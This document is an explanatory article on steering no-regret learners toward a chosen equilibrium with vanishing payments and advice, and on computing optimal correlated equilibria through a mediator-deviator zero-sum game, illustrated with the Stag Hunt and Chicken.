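# Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium

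## The steering problem and where it came from

In game theory, the steering problem is how to lead players who learn from experience to a good stable outcome, using payments whose average shrinks to zero. The Stag Hunt, a standard example in the field, shows why players might need this help. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare without seeing the other's choice. Either can catch a hare alone, which is worth 1/2, but catching a stag takes both of them. If both hunt the stag, each gets 1, while a hunter who hunts it alone gets 0.

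| Payoff to a hunter | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 1 | 0 |
| Hunts hare | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Hunting stag together is a Nash equilibrium because neither hunter could gain by switching alone. Hunting hare is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to stag alone would drop from 1/2 to 0. The stag equilibrium is worth twice as much to each hunter, but the definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't favor it.

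Suppose the hunters play many rounds and learn as they go. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single fixed strategy in every past round. If a hunter goes for stag in 100 rounds and the partner joins in only 30 of them, the hunter has earned 30, hare would have earned 50, and the regret is 20. A no-regret learner is a player whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that regret per round goes to zero. Total regret may still grow forever. For example, if it grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it reaches 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, while regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Many standard algorithms have a no-regret guarantee, including counterfactual regret minimization, which came out of research on poker programs. The no-regret assumption appeals to theorists because it leaves open how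 a player picks its strategies.

It also doesn't determine where the players end up. Two hunters who hunt hare in every round have no regret, since hare is the best reply to a partner who always hunts hare. The same is true of two who always hunt stag. The first few rounds can determine which outcome a pair reaches. Suppose each hunter tracks what each action would have earned so far and favors the one with the higher total. Stag earns more than hare only if the partner hunts stag more than half the time. If both hunters start out hunting stag slightly less than half the time, hare's total pulls ahead, both hunt hare more often, and its lead grows.

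### Two papers by ten authors

In June 2023, ten researchers, among them Brian Hu Zhang, Gabriele Farina, Vincent Conitzer, Tuomas Sandholm and Nicola Gatti, posted two papers on this difficulty. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2024) studies a mediator, an outside party that watches the game and pays the players. *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) shows how to find the best equilibrium in the first place, by turning the search into a contest between two players. This second paper came out first, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, and the steering paper followed at EC 2024, a conference on economics and computation.

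In the computation paper, Zhang and colleagues explain why finding an arbitrary equilibrium is not enough outside two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In those games, any one equilibrium is arguably enough, and programs built on that fact have beaten the best human poker players. In other games, different equilibria can give players very different payoffs, and players who each follow a different equilibrium may not be in equilibrium at all. For example, two drivers heading toward each other will crash if each follows the equilibrium in which the other swerves. No-regret learning leads to various kinds of correlated equilibrium (rules for recommending actions that every player does best to follow if the others do), but theorists know little about which one the learners reach.

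Other researchers had already tried to guide learners. According to the steering paper by Zhang and colleagues, Balcan and co-authors gave advice to a subset of the players and could guarantee only an approximately optimal result. Deng and co-authors studied a player who faces a single no-regret learner and can influence it only through their own moves in the game. The mediator in the steering paper has more power than either, since it can pay the players and, in some versions, also advise them.

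### The problem stated exactly

The definition covers normal-form games like the Stag Hunt, in which all players choose one action simultaneously, and extensive-form games, which unfold over a tree of moves, possibly with chance events and hidden information. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The mediator knows the game and has a target equilibrium $d$, which in the basic version is a Nash equilibrium without randomization. Its only information about how the players choose is a function $R(T)$ that bounds every player's regret after $T$ rounds and grows more slowly than $T$.

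In each round $t$ the mediator sets a payment function $p_i^{(t)}$ for each player $i$. This fixes what the player will receive for every combination of strategies, somewhere between 0 and a cap $P$. Payments are never negative, so the mediator cannot fine anyone. The players then choose their strategies $x^{(t)}$, and each collects its payoff from the game plus its payment. Regret takes the payments into account, and this is what gives the mediator its hold: a learner that keeps passing up an offered bonus builds up regret. (Since a round can now yield anything from 0 to $P+1$, Zhang and colleagues divide regret by $P+1$ to keep it on a common scale. They also require payments to be linear in a player's own strategy and continuous in the others', which ensures that the game with payments still has a Nash equilibrium.)

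The mediator has two goals. The average realized payment, even to the player who receives most, must go to zero as the number of rounds grows:

$$\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_i^{(t)}(x^{(t)}) \to 0.$$

So must the directness gap, the distance between the outcomes reached on average and those of the target:

$$\sum_{z}\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{x}^{(t)}[z]-\hat{d}[z]\right| \to 0.$$

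Here $z$ runs over all the ways the game can end, $\hat{x}^{(t)}[z]$ is the probability that the strategies of round $t$ lead to $z$, and $\hat{d}[z]$ is the same probability under the target. If the target is for both hunters to hunt stag, and they do so in 90 percent of rounds but both hunt hare in the other 10 percent, the gap is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If they never both hunt stag, the gap is 2, the maximum.

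The payment goal applies only to money the mediator actually pays. The mediator can therefore promise to compensate a hunter left alone with the stag, since this promise costs nothing once both hunt it.

The directness gap depends only on outcomes, not on the players' full strategies. In a game over a tree, a strategy includes plans for situations that never come up. Suppose the target has one player end the game immediately, so that a second player never gets to move. The second player's plan for that move then changes neither the outcome nor anyone's payoff in the game. Players could not observe through play whether that plan matched the target, and the game's own payoffs give the second player no reason to make it match. The gap is also an average over rounds, so the players may stray early on or occasionally, as long as the share of rounds in which they do so shrinks toward zero.

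### How much the mediator may spend

Steering is trivial if the mediator has unlimited money, because it can pay players in every round to play the target strategy. No payoff in the game exceeds 1, so a bonus slightly above 1 for playing that strategy makes it the best choice whatever the others do.

At the other extreme, give the mediator a fixed sum $M$ to last for all time. However large the sum, Zhang and colleagues prove that there is a game in which it is not enough. Their game has two players who want to match:

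| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The mediator wants both players to play B and knows only that their regret stays within $2\sqrt{T}$. The proof constructs players who satisfy this bound but whom no payment plan can steer to B.

For the first $M^2$ rounds, the players play any Nash equilibrium of whatever game the mediator's payments create. They accumulate no regret, because none of them could have done better by switching. Meanwhile, the regret they are allowed grows to $2\sqrt{M^2} = 2M$.

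From then on, the players check the payments in each round. If both playing A is still an equilibrium with the payments included, they play it, again without regret. If it is not, the mediator must have offered one player more than 1/2 to switch from A while the other stays, because a player who switches alone gets 0 from the game instead of 1/2. The players then choose a combination of actions that triggers a payment of that size, and the mediator has to make it.

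This can happen in at most $2M$ rounds, because each one takes more than 1/2 from the budget. Each such round may leave a player with regret of at most $P+1$, which counts as 1 after the division by $P+1$. Total regret therefore never exceeds $2M$, which is exactly the allowance the players built up while they waited, so they are still no-regret learners. They play A together in all but at most $M^2 + 2M$ rounds, or 120 out of a million with a budget of 10, so the directness gap goes to 2.

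These players are contrived, since they know the budget and work together to exhaust it. Two score-keeping learners in the Stag Hunt might need only a finite amount of payment at first, after which stag would stay ahead without more. But a mediator that knows only a bound on regret cannot tell which kind of player it faces, so it cannot guarantee success on a fixed budget.

Zhang and colleagues choose an intermediate budget, under which total spending may grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of rounds. This is equivalent to the payment goal. For instance, a total that grows like $T^{3/4}$ averages 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 per round after 100 million. A separate cap, $P$, limits what the mediator may offer in a single round. Whether a constant cap suffices depends on how much of the players' strategies the mediator can see.

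### The link to Cooperative AI

"Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium" draws its motivation from game theory and economics, specifically equilibrium selection, information design and mechanism design. In information design, one party influences what others do by deciding what they get to know. Mechanism design is the writing of rules, such as those of an auction. Models of information design usually assume that the players will play the equilibrium the designer intended. Steering drops that assumption and uses payments to bring the equilibrium about.

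Conitzer is the main link between this work and AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave him USD 500,000 for 2021 to 2025 to set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, which works on the decision theory and game theory that might help advanced machine agents cooperate. Conitzer thanks the foundation in the steering paper. The foundation was one of several funders. The US National Science Foundation and the Army Research Office supported Sandholm's group, and an Italian AI project supported Gatti's.

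In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) use the Stag Hunt to show that players can understand the payoffs perfectly and still fail to cooperate, because there is more than one equilibrium. They observe that moving to a cooperative equilibrium is often harder than staying in one, since players who have always hunted hare, for example, have no experience of hunting stag together. The remedies they discuss include communication between the players and institutions, which may select an equilibrium or change the payoffs. They also describe a planner's point of view, list mediators among the things a planner might influence, and ask "what nudges and structures would steer these emergent equilibria in desirable directions". Steering with vanishing payments is one precise answer to that question, although Dafoe and colleagues do not propose it.

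Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) come closer in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. They point out that learning algorithms are often guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but not an optimal one, and that most AI researchers have settled for computing or learning any equilibrium. This is partly because finding an optimal Nash equilibrium is NP-hard even when there are two players who each choose once, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They want the builders of advanced AI to confront equilibrium selection "head-on", though mediators hardly figure in their agenda.

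Their opening example also shows that vanishing payments, which can move players from a bad equilibrium to a good one, cannot keep them at an outcome that is not an equilibrium. Two AI agents jointly provide a service that is only as good as its weaker part, and each picks a quality from 0 to 7. Both care almost entirely about the overall quality, with a slight bonus for whoever picks the lower number. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 gets 10. Each agent has the same incentive to undercut the other at every quality above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, and no-regret learners end up there. A mediator could hold the agents at 7 only by paying each of them at least 1 per round forever, since otherwise they would regret not having undercut.

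Groups of AI agents already interfere with one another. *Worse Together* (2026) reports experiments in which each agent served a different user and the users' requests competed for shared resources. The groups did worse than a single agent serving everybody. This is some evidence for the practical concern, but not evidence that steering would help, because nobody paid the agents to change their behavior and agents of this kind need not be no-regret learners. Using a single agent also removes the game altogether, whereas a steering mediator leaves every player pursuing its own interests and changes only which actions serve those interests.

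## How payments and advice bring learners to a known equilibrium

A mediator that already knows its target equilibrium can build on an older result about promises. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, studied an outside party who cannot change a game's rules, forbid actions or fine anyone, but whose promises of payment the players believe. In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. The fast one is worth 6 to an agent that has it alone and the slow one 4, and sharing a provider halves its worth to each. To keep the agents apart, the outside party promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both pick the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both pick the slow one. With the promises included, the payoffs are:

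| Agent 1's payoff, agent 2's payoff | Agent 2 picks fast | Agent 2 picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 picks slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Agent 1 now does better with fast, and agent 2 with slow, whatever the other does. So agent 1 chooses fast, agent 2 chooses slow, and the outside party owes neither of the payments it promised.

A k-implementation is a set of promised payments that secures the desired outcome at a cost of at most k, assuming only that players avoid dominated strategies (those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse). Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the minimum cost of securing a single outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to switch. Getting both agents to share the fast provider would cost 2, since either could earn 4 instead of 3 by moving to the slow one. The cost is zero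 if and only if the outcome is an equilibrium, because then nobody can gain by switching alone.

The method gives players a reason to collude. In the example, both agents could pick the fast provider, trigger the payment and split 16 instead of 10.

### A payment rule for normal-form games

Free promises are almost enough to steer learners, but they can leave the target action tied with another one. A no-regret learner can play either of two tied actions forever, because a tie causes no regret. Zhang and colleagues break ties with a small bonus. A player who takes its target action receives $\alpha$, plus 1 if any other player deviates. A player who doesn't take it receives nothing. When players randomize, the expected payment is

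$$p_i(x) = (d_i\cdot x_i)\Big(\alpha + 1 - \prod_{j\neq i} d_j\cdot x_j\Big),$$

where $d_j\cdot x_j$ is the probability that player $j$ takes its target action.

In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag now earns $1+\alpha$ whatever the other hunter does, while hunting hare still earns 1/2. The mediator pays the full $1+\alpha$ to a player who hunts stag alone, but only $\alpha$ to each player once both hunt stag, because the other 1 then comes from the game.

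The rule works in every normal-form game. If all the other players take their target actions, a player's own target action is already a best reply, and the bonus makes it better than any other action by at least $\alpha$. If another player deviates, the extra payment of 1 is as much as any other action could earn in the game, so the target action is still better by at least $\alpha$.

Regret then limits how often players can stray. Let $\delta_i^{(t)}$ be the probability that player $i$ does not take its target action in round $t$. Straying costs the player at least $\alpha\delta_i^{(t)}$ in that round, compared with always taking the target action. As long as $\alpha\le 1$, payoff and payment together never exceed 3, so a player whose scaled regret stays within $R(T)$ can lose at most $3R(T)$ in this way. Summing over $n$ players gives

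$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^{(t)} \;\le\; \frac{3nR(T)}{\alpha T} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}, \qquad \varepsilon=\frac{4nR(T)}{T}.$$

The probability that any player strays in a given round is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. The directness gap is at most twice this probability, so it is at most $2\varepsilon/\alpha$. In each round, a player is paid at most the bonus $\alpha$, plus 1 if another player strays, so the average payment is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon/\alpha$. A larger bonus makes the players comply sooner but costs more. Setting $\alpha=\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ bounds both the gap and the average payment by $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

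For two players with $R(T)=\sqrt{T}$, this bound is about 0.57 after 10,000 rounds and 0.057 after 100 million rounds. It shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so the total paid may still grow like $T^{3/4}$. That total could be as much as 5,700 per player after 10,000 rounds and 5.7 million after 100 million rounds.

Steering can cost much less in particular games. In the Stag Hunt, the payment for being left alone already makes hunting stag worth 1/2 more than hunting hare, so the mediator can drop the bonus. Under the same regret bound, each hunter then hunts hare in at most 400 of the first 10,000 rounds, and the average payment is at most 0.04.

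### Game trees under full feedback

Extensive-form games need a different payment rule. Payments in the steering problem must be linear in a player's own strategy, but a payment for following an entire plan exactly is not linear in the probabilities that describe strategies in a game tree. What the mediator can see also matters. Under full feedback, it sees each player's whole strategy, including what the player would have done at points the game did not reach.

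In one example game, player 1 can stop, for a payoff of 1/2, or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 either punishes, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0, or rewards, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1. Player 2 earns the same either way. In the target equilibrium, player 1 stops, and player 2 would punish if player 1 continued. But if player 2 plans to reward instead, player 1 does better by continuing.

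The scheme of Zhang and colleagues for full feedback, FullFeedbackSteer, pays

$$p_i(x)=\alpha\, d_i\cdot x_i+\big[u_i(x_i,d_{-i})-u_i(x_i,x_{-i})\big]-\min_{x_i'}\big[u_i(x_i',d_{-i})-u_i(x_i',x_{-i})\big].$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff from the game, and $-i$ stands for all the other players. The first term is a bonus that rises with the probability that the player's strategy makes the target moves. The second term compensates the player when the others deviate from the target, so that the player earns what it would have if they had all followed it.

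In the example, player 1 should get 0 for continuing, but player 2's plan to reward would give it 1. The second term is therefore $-1$ for continuing and 0 for stopping. The mediator cannot impose a fine of 1, so the third term adds 1 for either action. Player 1 then earns 1.5 plus the bonus for stopping and 1 for continuing. Apart from the bonus, it earns 1/2 more by stopping, as it would if player 2 planned to punish.

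The third term adds the same amount whatever the player chooses, so it does not affect the player's incentives. Each player faces the same choice as if everyone else already complied, plus the bonus, so the direct strategy is strictly best. The regret argument then works much as before. With $\alpha=\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the average payment and the directness gap are both at most $3|Z|\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $|Z|$ is the number of ways the game can end, once $T$ is large enough that $\alpha\le 1/|Z|$. No single payment exceeds 3. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the rate is again $T^{-1/4}$, with a larger constant. For two players and 10 possible endings, the bound is 0.85 after 100 million rounds and 0.085 after a trillion.

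### Why seeing only the moves makes steering harder

Under trajectory feedback, the mediator sees only the moves players actually make and can base payments only on those moves. This restriction makes no difference in a normal-form game, where every player moves and payments depend only on the actions taken. For game trees, however, Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed cap on payments is high enough to steer players in every game.

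The proof uses a Stag Hunt with $n$ hunters. A random draw picks one of $n+1$ equally likely cases. In each of the first $n$, a different hunter hunts alone and gets 1/2 for hare or 0 for stag, while the others get 0. In the remaining case, all the hunters hunt together and choose in turn, starting from a random hunter. If one picks hare, the game ends immediately and everyone gets 0. If all pick stag, each gets 1. A hunter whose turn it is does not know whether it is hunting alone. On average, a hunter earns $1/(n+1)$ if all pick stag and half as much by picking hare, so "all stag" and "all hare" are both equilibria.

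If every hunter picks hare, a hunter who switches to stag loses 1/2 each time it hunts alone. The mediator can make up this loss in only two places. The first is when the hunter picks stag alone, but solo hunts happen just as often after everyone has switched to stag, so the mediator would have to keep paying. The second is when the hunter opens the joint hunt with stag and the next hunter picks hare. These payments would stop once everyone picked stag, but a hunter opens the joint hunt only $1/n$ as often as it hunts alone, so each payment would have to exceed $n/2$. With 100 hunters, that is more than 50, although no payoff in the game is above 1.

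For any cap $P$, the mediator therefore cannot steer a game with about $4P$ hunters. In the proof, the hunters pick hare whenever "all hare" is still an equilibrium with the payments included, and otherwise play any other equilibrium. They never have regret, and in every round the mediator either gets a poor outcome or pays a substantial amount. Under full feedback, the mediator can avoid this problem by paying a solo hunter for stag only while the others still plan to pick hare.

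### Steering with a growing cap

Steering works again if the cap may grow with the number of rounds. The scheme, TrajectorySteer, gives each player a small bonus $\alpha$ if all players complied on the path the game took. If somebody strayed, those who complied get a large payment $P$. The mediator needs to know the players' payoffs only to choose a target that is an equilibrium. In later schemes, from *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026), the mediator learns the payoffs along the way.

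The proof cannot rely on making compliance each player's best choice whatever the others do. In the game with stopping and continuing, player 1 prefers to continue as long as player 2 plans to reward. The mediator cannot see that plan when player 1 stops. If it paid player 1 more to stop, it would have to keep paying at the target. It can instead offer player 2 the payment $P$ for punishing whenever player 1 continues. Player 1 has a reason to stop only after player 2 has learned to punish. Zhang and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, since each player's incentive to comply may depend on others having learned to comply first. Some players may move away from the target before they move toward it.

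The proof therefore has to bound everybody's deviations together. Let $\Delta$ be the average probability of straying, added up over the players, and let $\varepsilon$ now stand for $R(T)/T$. For large enough $P$, the central inequality is

$$\Delta\le\frac{2P\varepsilon}{\alpha-4|Z|/P}.$$

The numerator grows with $P$ because regret is measured relative to the size of the offers, so larger offers allow mistakes that lose more payoff. The denominator is the bonus minus an allowance for what a player can still gain from the others' mistakes, which become rarer as $P$ grows. The average payment is at most $\alpha+P\Delta$. The theorem sets $P$ to $2\sqrt{|Z|}/\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and makes the bonus twice the allowance, so $\alpha=8|Z|/P$. The directness gap is then at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and the average payment is at most $2\alpha$, or $8\sqrt{|Z|}\,\varepsilon^{1/4}$. For regret of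 order $\sqrt{T}$, the gap shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ but the average payment shrinks only like $T^{-1/8}$, while the cap $P$ grows like $T^{1/8}$.

These constants make the guarantees weak unless the game is repeated a very large number of times. In a game with 10 possible endings and $R(T)=\sqrt{T}$, the theorem's condition $\alpha\le 1$ requires at least about 655 million rounds. After a trillion rounds, the cap $P$ is 200 and the bonus is 0.4. The directness gap is then at most 0.002, but the bound on the average payment is still 0.8, in a game where no payoff exceeds 1. Lowering that bound to 0.1 would take about $1.7\times 10^{19}$ rounds.

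### Why some targets require advice

All the targets so far are equilibria in which nobody randomizes. Payments alone cannot always steer players to a mixed equilibrium, even in a game with two players and two actions. Suppose each player gets 1 if both choose the same action and $-1$ otherwise, and the mediator wants their joint payoff to be as low as possible. The mediator might want this because a third party loses 10 whenever the two match. The worst equilibrium for the players is for each to choose at random with equal odds, for an average joint payoff of 0.

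Zhang and colleagues consider players who see the payments in each round and then play an equilibrium of the resulting game, choosing one without randomization if it exists. Such players never have regret. If they choose the same action, their joint payoff is 2 and the mediator has missed its target. If they choose different actions, each could gain 2 in the game by switching, so the mediator must be paying each of them at least 2.

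The players randomize only if the payments leave no equilibrium in fixed actions. In that case, at least one player, say player 1, wants to leave the outcome where both choose A, so the mediator must be offering player 1 more than 2 for choosing B against A. Player 1 is content after switching to B, so player 2 must want to switch to B as well. Once both choose B, player 1 must want to switch back to A, so the mediator must also be offering player 1 more than 2 for choosing A against B. Both mismatched outcomes therefore carry a payment above 2. In every case, the joint payoff plus twice the total payment is at least 2. If the payments vanish on average, the joint payoff must approach 2, but the target is a joint payoff of 0.

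Advice solves this problem. The mediator can toss a coin for each player and privately recommend the result. If the other player obeys, a player does equally well with either action, so obeying is an equilibrium in which the players themselves do not randomize. Monderer and Tennenholtz had already used recommendations in this way. They promise a large payment to a player who obeys when somebody else does not, and nothing when everybody obeys. This implements any mixed or correlated equilibrium of a normal-form game for free.

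Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to game trees by adding the mediator as a player. Before each move, the mediator, which knows everything that has happened so far, privately recommends an action to the player about to choose. It stops giving advice after two players have disobeyed, which keeps the enlarged game from becoming too big. For a fixed way of giving advice, "always obey" is a single strategy that involves no randomizing by the player. A way of giving advice is a Bayes-correlated equilibrium if always obeying is an equilibrium for the players. The direct strategy is then to follow the advice, and FullFeedbackSteer and TrajectorySteer can both steer players to it.

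This covers a very wide range of targets, including mixed Nash equilibria and extensive-form correlated equilibria (EFCEs), in which each recommendation stays hidden until its player must move. But the bounds now depend on the size of the enlarged game, whose number of endings may be as large as the cube of the original number. If 10 endings became 1,000, the guarantee for TrajectorySteer would not begin until about $6.6\times 10^{16}$ rounds. The cube is a loose estimate, and Zhang and colleagues did not try to find the best constants.

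### What happened in experiments

The experiments needed far less. Zhang and colleagues tested TrajectorySteer on players that learn with CFR+, a fast variant of counterfactual regret minimization, in four standard test games:

- a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a very small poker game
- Sheriff, in which a smuggler may load an illegal item and offer bribes to avoid inspection
- Battleship on two-by-two grids, with two shots per player and a double penalty for losing one's own ships
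- a ridesharing game, in which two drivers compete for passengers and get nothing if they reach one simultaneously

In each game, the best equilibrium of each of several kinds, including the best EFCE, was computed beforehand, and the mediator then steered the players toward it. "Best" meant the highest total payoff, except in poker, a zero-sum game, where it meant the highest payoff for player 1. The players first learned for ten rounds without payments. The mediator then used a fixed $P$ of 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the game's range of payoffs.

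The players moved toward the best value of the objective in all four games and for every kind of equilibrium tested. In most cases they reached the exact equilibrium after a finite number of rounds. Larger values of $P$ sped up convergence but increased the payments.

These runs did not use the theorem's settings, which Zhang and colleagues considered too extreme for practice. Instead, they kept $P$ fixed and adjusted $\alpha$ during play according to how far the players were from complying. The results therefore don't confirm the theorem's rates. They also don't contradict the proof that a fixed cap must fail in some games, because that proof uses a game built to defeat the cap and players that choose whichever equilibrium suits them. The results suggest that ordinary learners in ordinary small games are much easier to steer than in the worst case, although CFR+ was the only learning algorithm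 used in these four games.

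## Computing the best equilibrium by learning, and steering toward it at the same time

A steering mediator needs a target. Ordinary no-regret learning is a poor way to find a good one, because it gives no control over which correlated equilibrium the players reach. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each either swerves or drives straight:

| Driver 1's payoff, driver 2's payoff | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 drives straight |
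|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Driver 1 drives straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The correlated equilibria of this game have total payoffs from 7.2 to 10.5. In the worst one, the drivers crash 20 percent of the time, and only one of them swerves the rest of the time. In the best one, both swerve half the time, and each driver swerves alone a quarter of the time. No-regret learners could end up at either of these equilibria or anywhere in between.

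The best equilibrium works because each driver sees only their own recommendation. A driver who receives "swerve" can infer that the other will also swerve with probability 2/3. Swerving and driving straight then both earn 14/3 on average, so the driver gains nothing by disobeying. A driver who receives "straight" knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying but would get only 6 by swerving. If the mediator recommended swerving to both drivers any more often, a driver told to swerve would do better by driving straight.

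### Which best equilibria are hard to find

In a normal-form game, the conditions for obedience are linear in the probabilities of the recommendations. Linear programming, which maximizes a linear objective under linear constraints, can therefore find the best correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

*Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) extends this method to game trees by treating the mediator as an additional player. The difficulty of finding the best equilibrium then depends on what the mediator may remember. In a communication equilibrium, players report their private information to the mediator and may lie. In a certification equilibrium, they may withhold information but not lie. In both cases the mediator can use everything it hears, so finding the best equilibrium takes polynomial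 time.

In an EFCE, the mediator must advise each player without using what it learned from the other players' moves, since its advice could otherwise reveal that information. This makes finding the best EFCE NP-hard. Finding the best equilibrium is also NP-hard for two "coarse" kinds, in which players must decide whether to follow a recommendation before they see it.

The rules about lying and remembering can greatly affect the players' payoffs. In one small version of Sheriff, the smuggling game, the total payoff is 0.82 in the best communication equilibrium and 10 in the best certification equilibrium.

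Researchers have since filled in most of the map for game trees:

| Kind of equilibrium | Finding any one | Finding the best one |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, certification, Bayes-correlated | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| EFCE and the two coarse kinds | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Normal-form correlated equilibrium | In PPAD | EXPTIME-hard |

Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* that the problems in the middle row are no harder than NP. In the last row's games, each player receives a recommendation for the entire game before it starts. Horn proved in 2026 that finding the best equilibrium of this kind is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time method can exist.

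Finding even one equilibrium of this kind was a major open problem. In *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) showed, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, that the problem is in PPAD, a class that also contains finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. This result does not provide an efficient method, since nobody knows one for the hardest problems in PPAD.

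### A contest between a mediator and a deviator

In the computation paper, Zhang and colleagues turn the search for the best equilibrium into a zero-sum game. One player, the mediator, chooses how to give advice. The other, the deviator, looks for profitable ways to disobey it. The mediator's score is the objective minus a charge for whatever the deviator finds:

$$\max_{\mu}\min_{x}\; u_0(\mu,d)-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[u_i(\mu,x_i,d_{-i})-u_i(\mu,d)\big].$$

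Here $\mu$ is the way of giving advice, $u_0$ is the objective, and $d$ means that everybody obeys. The bracket is what player $i$ would gain by following strategy $x_i$ instead of the advice while the others obey. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the mediator's penalty for each unit of this gain. An equilibrium incurs no penalty, because nobody can gain by disobeying the advice.

Suppose that the mediator in Chicken recommends swerving to both drivers with probability $q$ and divides the remaining probability equally between the two unequal outcomes. If the drivers obey, their total payoff is $9+3q$. When $q$ is above 1/2, each driver can gain $2q-1$ by driving straight after the advice to swerve, so the mediator's score is

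$$9+3q-2\lambda(2q-1).$$

At $\lambda=1/2$, the multiplier is too small. The mediator scores highest by always telling both drivers to swerve, which gives $12-1=11$, but the drivers would not obey. At $\lambda=1$, the same advice scores 10, less than the best equilibrium's 10.5. The critical value is $\lambda=3/4$, where every $q$ from 1/2 to 1 scores 10.5. Above it, the best equilibrium is the mediator's only optimal choice. Zhang and colleagues prove that every game has a finite critical multiplier $\lambda^*$, above which the mediator's optimal choices are exactly the optimal equilibria.

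This contest can be written as a game tree, so that existing programs for zero-sum games apply to it. A coin toss decides whether there is a deviator. If there is, a second random draw decides which player the deviator replaces, and everybody else obeys. The mediator sees neither result, so it cannot limit its good advice to the cases where there is no deviator.

In Chicken with $\lambda=1$, the mediator receives four times the drivers' total payoff if there is no deviator, and loses four times the deviator's payoff if there is one. Suppose it always recommends that both drivers swerve. It gets 48 if there is no deviator. If there is one, the deviator drives straight and gets 7, so the mediator loses 28. The average is 10, which matches the formula.

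### One game or a binary search

Rewards from −28 to 48 are a wide range for a game in which no driver gets more than 7, and the range grows with $\lambda$. The critical multiplier can be very large. Halving the players' payoffs while leaving the objective unchanged doubles it, because the gains from disobedience also halve and each unit of gain must be penalized twice as heavily.

The second formulation avoids large multipliers by checking whether the mediator can reach a given value $\tau$. The deviator now chooses to test either whether the objective falls short of $\tau$ or whether a particular player can gain by disobeying. The mediator can avoid a negative score only if there is an equilibrium worth at least $\tau$. In Chicken, it can do so for $\tau=10$ but not for $\tau=11$. At $\tau=11$, its best strategy is to recommend swerving to both drivers 60 percent of the time. This falls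 0.2 short of the required total, and each driver can still gain 0.2 by disobeying.

A binary search then finds the best value by solving a series of these games, each of which halves the range of possible values. If the objective lies between 0 and 1, seven games locate the best value to within 0.01. With all payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, rewards in each game stay between −2 and 2.

The small reward range matters for deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error and seldom reaches high precision. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value, the binary search only needs to solve its games to a precision of about $\varepsilon$. The single-game formulation needs about $\varepsilon/\lambda^*$, which is 0.0001 for an error of 0.01 and a critical multiplier of 100. Zhang and colleagues tried their deep learning method on the single-game formulation, but the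 rewards were too large for it to work. With methods that store every strategy explicitly, they found that this formulation was two to four times faster than the binary search in larger games, especially those with three players.

### How fast the learning converges

Both sides of the single game can use no-regret algorithms. The critical multiplier is usually unknown, so $\lambda$ grows with the planned number of rounds, $T$. As $\lambda$ increases, the possible gain from disobeying shrinks roughly like $1/\lambda$, but learning errors in the objective are magnified to order $\lambda/\sqrt{T}$ for standard algorithms. Setting $\lambda=T^{1/4}$ makes both shrink like $T^{-1/4}$.

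"Optimistic" algorithms, which use recent payoffs to predict the next ones, keep the two sides' combined regret proportional to $\lambda$ instead of $\lambda\sqrt{T}$. With $\lambda=\sqrt{T}$, both errors shrink like $T^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at this rate, compared with 100 million at the slower $T^{-1/4}$ rate.

These two rates apply to the mediator's average strategy over all rounds. Zhang and colleagues also prove last-iterate convergence, meaning that the mediator's latest strategy approaches an optimal equilibrium, at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$. The mediator can use that strategy without storing and averaging all the earlier ones.

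Independent learners without a mediator cannot generally achieve this in a reasonable time. Their latest strategies are not coordinated, so any equilibrium those strategies converged to would be an approximate Nash equilibrium, and finding one is believed to be intractable in general. A mediator makes convergence easier because its advice can correlate the players' actions.

### Learning against linear programming

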